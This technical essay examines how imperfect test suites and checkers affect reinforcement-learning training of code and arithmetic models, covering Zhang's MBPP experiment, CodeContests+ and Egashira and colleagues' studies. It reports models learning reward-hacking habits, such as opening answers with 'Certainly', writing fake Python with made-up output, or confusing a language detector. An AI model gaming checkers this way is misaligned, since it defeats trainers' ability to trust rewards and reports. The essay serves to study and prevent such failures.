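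Suppose the suite rejects 5 percent of correct programs and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 attempts at a problem are correct, the suite rewards 190 correct programs and 80 wrong ones, so 30 percent of the rewarded programs are wrong. If only 20 attempts are correct, it rewards 19 correct programs and 98 wrong ones, and the share is 84 percent. A much stricter suite helps, but hard problems remain a weak point:

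| Attempts that are correct | Wrong share of rewards, suite accepts 10% of wrong programs | Wrong share of rewards, suite accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 30% | 4% |
| 2% | 84% | 34% |

These shares do not settle what the policy learns. That depends on whether the same wrong programs earn the reward each time.

### Errors that average out

Suppose the suite errs at random, as if it tossed a weighted coin for each program. A correct program then earns $1-\beta$ on average and a wrong one earns $\alpha$. The difference is

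$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta,$$

or 0.85 in the example. The update subtracts the group's mean reward, which on the problem with 2 percent correct attempts is 0.117. A correct program earns 0.833 more than that on average, and a wrong one earns 0.017 less. So although 84 percent of the rewards go to wrong programs, the update still favours correct ones, because 90 percent of the wrong attempts earn nothing.

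Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case with a simplified model of GRPO in which the policy chooses among a few ways of answering. If $J$ is positive, the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Random errors that leave $J$ positive therefore mainly slow training, roughly doubling the number of steps when $J$ is 0.5. The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python while randomly corrupting the verdicts, and the model went from improving to getting worse where $J$ crossed zero.

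In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out that $J$ is not the exact factor in GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. They report that in the experiments by Rad and colleagues, random errors with $J = 0.3$ lowered the final score from 20.8 to 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and to 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With a fixed training budget, random errors therefore do lower the final score, and false acceptances lower it more.

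*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied the rates of random false acceptances and false rejections in training on unit tests. The best score in a run was 0.892 when both rates were 5 percent, 0.878 when false acceptances rose to 50 percent, and 0.781 when both rates were 50 percent. Nearly all the settings had a single run, so the small differences mean little. This tolerance of random errors may not extend to real checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi, when a small language model gave the verdicts in the same study, the best score was 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a larger model. The small model may have made more mistakes, but a model's mistakes also tend to follow patterns, unlike the random errors.

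### Errors that repeat

A test suite's mistakes are almost all systematic. The four-year suite, for example, accepts Program B every time the policy writes it. A suite that accepts 10 percent of wrong programs usually accepts the same ones every time and always rejects the rest.

The reward does not correct a wrong program that always passes. Program B always passes and earns 1, while a correct program earns $1-\beta$. The two therefore earn the same if the suite never rejects correct programs, and Program B earns $\beta$ more if it sometimes does.

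Suppose that on the leap-year task 20 percent of the policy's programs are correct, 8 percent are Program B and 72 percent are wrong programs that the suite rejects. The false acceptance rate is 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. Training now shrinks the rejected programs to 18 percent, and the other two groups grow in proportion:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 20% | 59% |
| Program B | 8% | 23% |
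| Wrong programs that the suite rejects | 72% | 18% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 57% |
| Wrong share of rewarded programs | 29% | 29% |

The false acceptance rate rises from 10 to 57 percent even though the suite stays the same and the policy makes no new kind of mistake. The rate rises because training removes the wrong programs that the suite can catch and leaves the ones it can't. If the suite had instead accepted a random 10 percent of wrong programs, the share of rewards going to wrong programs would have fallen to about 7 percent.

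The model by Rad and colleagues predicts a worse outcome, in which training converges on the fully rewarded way of answering that was most common at the start. They derive this for correct answers, but the update depends only on rewards, so the result should also hold for a wrong program that always passes. If Program B were more common at the start than any single correct version, training would converge on it. However, the model treats each problem separately, while what a language model learns on one problem affects its answers to others, so only training runs can show how often this happens.

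### The MBPP comparison

In an audit of training tasks, Rajan suggested training on weak tests and on repaired tests and comparing the results. Zhang ran a version of this experiment on MBPP in July 2026, after preregistering the tasks, the main analysis and the threshold for a harmful difference.

Zhang compared two sets of training runs that differed only in their reward. One set rewarded programs that passed MBPP's original tests, about three per task. The other rewarded programs that passed the extra tests of MBPP+, the EvalPlus project's extension of MBPP, which has about 105 tests per task. Both sets trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps. Zhang repeated each run with five random seeds, then tested the models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 HumanEval problems, always with the extra tests.

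The models trained on the extra tests did better by 0.20 percentage points. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin for harm that Zhang had set. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but there was no effect of similar size on new tasks.

The bound is less reassuring given how little the models improved. Both sets of runs gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it. When training gains are small, a weak test suite also has little gain to reduce.

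The extra tests also made mistakes. Of the 2,821 suspect programs in the classification described earlier, only 47.57 percent were verified as wrong, and some of the rest were correct programs that an extra test rejected. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 36 to 61 percent, because the programs cluster in a few tasks. The experiment therefore compared a suite that accepts wrong programs with one that sometimes rejects correct ones, which may have narrowed the gap.

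A small audit before training predicted which tasks would most often accept wrong programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the extra ones. The ranking of tasks by this share closely matched their ranking by the same share during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 46 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2 percent on the other 173. The audit missed 74 weak tasks that programs written during training later exposed, mainly because 16 samples per task were too few.

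### Why the rate did not grow

If the policy were learning to exploit the weak tests, the share of rewarded programs that fail the extra tests should have risen during training. It was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of the run and 15.2 percent in the last, a change within the noise. When Zhang repeated the design, the share fell slightly with deepseek-coder-1.3b and stayed flat with Llama-3.2-1B. Fresh runs of 800 steps with these two models also showed no rise, but the Llama runs would more often than not have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

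Zhang's explanation is that the weak tests selected for mistakes the models already made before training. On 9 of the 11 tasks with the most persistent false acceptances, the untrained models' accepted wrong programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. On the largest of these tasks, all 55 verified wrong programs differed from one another, and a search found no signs of deliberate hacking.

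The reward sometimes pushed in the wrong direction. In 12 to 14 percent of the groups where at least one candidate passed, every passing candidate failed the extra tests, so the update could strengthen only suspect programs. It is unclear why accepted wrong programs never became more common as a result. The runs may have been too short, or the wrong programs too varied for any one of them to dominate.

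In one later analysis, the Qwen models trained on the original tests were 1.60 points behind on the 47 new MBPP tasks whose original tests the audit had found weak, and 0.03 points behind on the other 81. This hints that training on the original tests did harm on tasks with weak tests. But Zhang chose the comparison after seeing the data, five tasks account for 60 percent of the difference, and the deepseek models showed the opposite pattern.

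The experiment did not test larger models, runs beyond 800 steps or longer programs. All the longer runs used the same 250 training tasks. SpecBench found that the gap between visible and held-out scores widened with program size, and MBPP's functions are short. Zhang does not claim that the result extends beyond the conditions tested.

### Better tests on contest problems

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that better tests improved training. Many tests in the original CodeContests collection came from randomly altering existing inputs, which often breaks a problem's rules. In a problem about graphs without cycles, for example, a random change can add a cycle, leaving the correct answer undefined.

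The researchers used much the same method as HardTests, with one model-written program to generate inputs for each problem and another to check them against the rules. Their checker also reported violations so that a model could correct the generator. They then ran the old and new tests on 1.72 million submissions already known to be correct or incorrect. The new tests were more accurate, especially at accepting correct programs. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on the same problems performed clearly better when trained with the new tests than with the old ones.

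The result is compatible with Zhang's because Zhang mainly removed false acceptances, while *CodeContests+* also removed many false rejections. In *HARDTESTGEN*'s comparison, the original tests rejected 10 to 14 percent of the correct programs that models wrote. An invalid test can reject correct programs every time, and if it rejects all of them, the policy can learn nothing useful from the problem. The better training result is therefore a reason to improve tests, but it cannot show how much harm the accepted wrong programs did.

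### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to an otherwise perfect checker and observed how the errors affected training. Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B were trained to add and subtract decimal numbers. With the error-free checker, they went from about 20 percent correct to about 90 percent in 500 steps.

Random errors at moderate levels only delayed learning. So did a checker that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the models learned to avoid the format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning for longer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

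When the checker wrongly accepted any answer close to the right one, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50. Learning stopped because the answers no longer differed in reward, and accuracy stayed on a plateau below that of normal training. A suite that accepts every program the policy writes would have the same effect.

In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and otherwise did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy plateaued at 64.3 percent, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the models wrote something like Python code and made up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent after normal training.

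The researchers explain the difference by what else comes with the word. For a feature $t$, let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain it and $A^*(y)$ the value that a perfect checker would give answer $y$ relative to the rest of its group. The *conditional advantage* is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

A feature's value is positive if answers with the feature are correct more often than answers without it. In runs that used many different three-token phrases as the feature, common phrases with a negative value led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative value faded away without affecting training.

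The initial false acceptance rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial rate, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward pushed every estimate in one direction.

### Whether the results conflict

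| | Zhang | Wang and colleagues | Egashira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Short Python functions | Contest problems | Arithmetic with decimals |
| Model parameters | 1 to 1.5 billion | 32 billion | 1.7 and 7 billion |
| Error in the weaker reward | Accepts some wrong programs | Accepts wrong programs and rejects correct ones | Accepts any answer with a chosen feature |
| Effect on what the model learned | Loss below 0.75 points | Clear disadvantage | Plateau or collapse |

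The first and last columns differ mostly because one habit can earn the reward on every task in one case but not in the other. A model that writes "python" always passes, while an honest attempt passes only when the arithmetic is right, so training strengthens the habit. Zhang's models had no such habit available. Their wrong programs were separate mistakes on separate tasks, and a mistake that passed on one task did not help on the next.

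Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They place Zhang's false acceptances among the errors that a policy cannot exploit, but a safer claim is that small models did not exploit them in 800 steps.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* illustrates how fast selection works when repeatable wrong answers are available. Its simplest learner was a search that kept and varied the ready-made answers that scored well on arithmetic problems. With a faulty checker, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15 percent of the answers met the strict standard. With the strict checker, the average reward was 0.76 and 76 percent of the answers met that standard. The wrong answers were in the starting pool, so the search did not have to invent them.

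A policy can learn habits of this kind in code too. Hidden tests stop it from storing answers, but not from skipping a rare case that most suites omit. If the suites for many tasks never include an empty list, a policy can leave out the check for one on all of those tasks without losing reward.

Evidence is limited for the systems that matter most. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few of the models exceed 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found audits of checkers for long tasks in which an agent uses tools, but no training studies of them.

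### Repeating the audit as the policy changes

As the leap-year example shows, an audit before training measures only how accurate a test suite is on the programs the policy writes at the start. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's outputs at the start and end of training. Trainers who want to be able to intervene also need measurements in between.

Programs that have just earned the reward are the most informative to sample, because they are the ones the update reinforces. At each audit, a trainer could draw 300 of them from as many tasks as possible and compare each with the reference on fresh inputs of every known kind. If 15 percent are wrong, the sampling error is about 4 points either way, so a rise from 15 to 25 percent between two audits would stand out. If none are wrong, the true share is probably below 1 percent. At 27 milliseconds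 per run, testing 300 programs on 1,000 inputs each would take a little over two hours of processor time.

A person or a capable model then has to read the programs that disagree with the reference, because some may be correct, as in Zhang's classification. If 15 percent disagree, that is about 45 programs.

A smaller sample of rejected programs reveals false rejections. The best tasks to sample from are those where hundreds of attempts have all failed, because the reward is the same whether the test is broken or the problem is very hard.

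Like a model judge, the stronger check should stay out of the reward, or training will favour the programs that it wrongly approves.

Errors can spread quickly between audits. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, with an audit every 100 steps, the checker would have been accepting almost everything for about 50 steps before an audit took place. It makes sense to audit before the first step, every 10 or 20 steps at the beginning, and less often once the figures settle. Any change that could alter the policy's programs, such as new tasks, new tools or more detailed test feedback, calls for another audit.

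If most of the rewarded programs on one task are wrong, the trainer can withdraw that task and repair its suite rather than stop the run. The same applies if a suite accepts wrong programs at least as often as correct ones, since $J$ is then zero or negative. Repairing a few suites can help a lot because false acceptances are concentrated in few tasks. Zhang estimates that repairing the worst 18 of 250 suites would remove about half of the false acceptances.

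A constant gap between the reward and the stronger check is also tolerable for a while, as in Zhang's runs, although it makes the reward useless as a measure of progress. The run should pause in any of three cases:

- The wrong share of rewarded programs, over all tasks, rises by more than the sampling error in two audits in a row.
- The reward keeps rising while the score on tasks outside the training set falls.
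- The same way of passing without solving the problem turns up on several unrelated tasks and becomes more common.

The last situation is the most urgent because it is where accuracy collapsed. A trainer can estimate the conditional advantage of such a habit by comparing how often programs with and without it pass the stronger check. If programs with the habit pass less often and are already common, a single audit is enough reason to stop.

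Repairing the tests and resuming may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues tried using the perfect checker on some steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that had reached a plateau, but preventing collapse required it on one step in two. In most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A trainer who finds a habit like this should go back to a checkpoint from before it spread, repair the suites that rewarded it, and audit those suites again on programs from that earlier policy.
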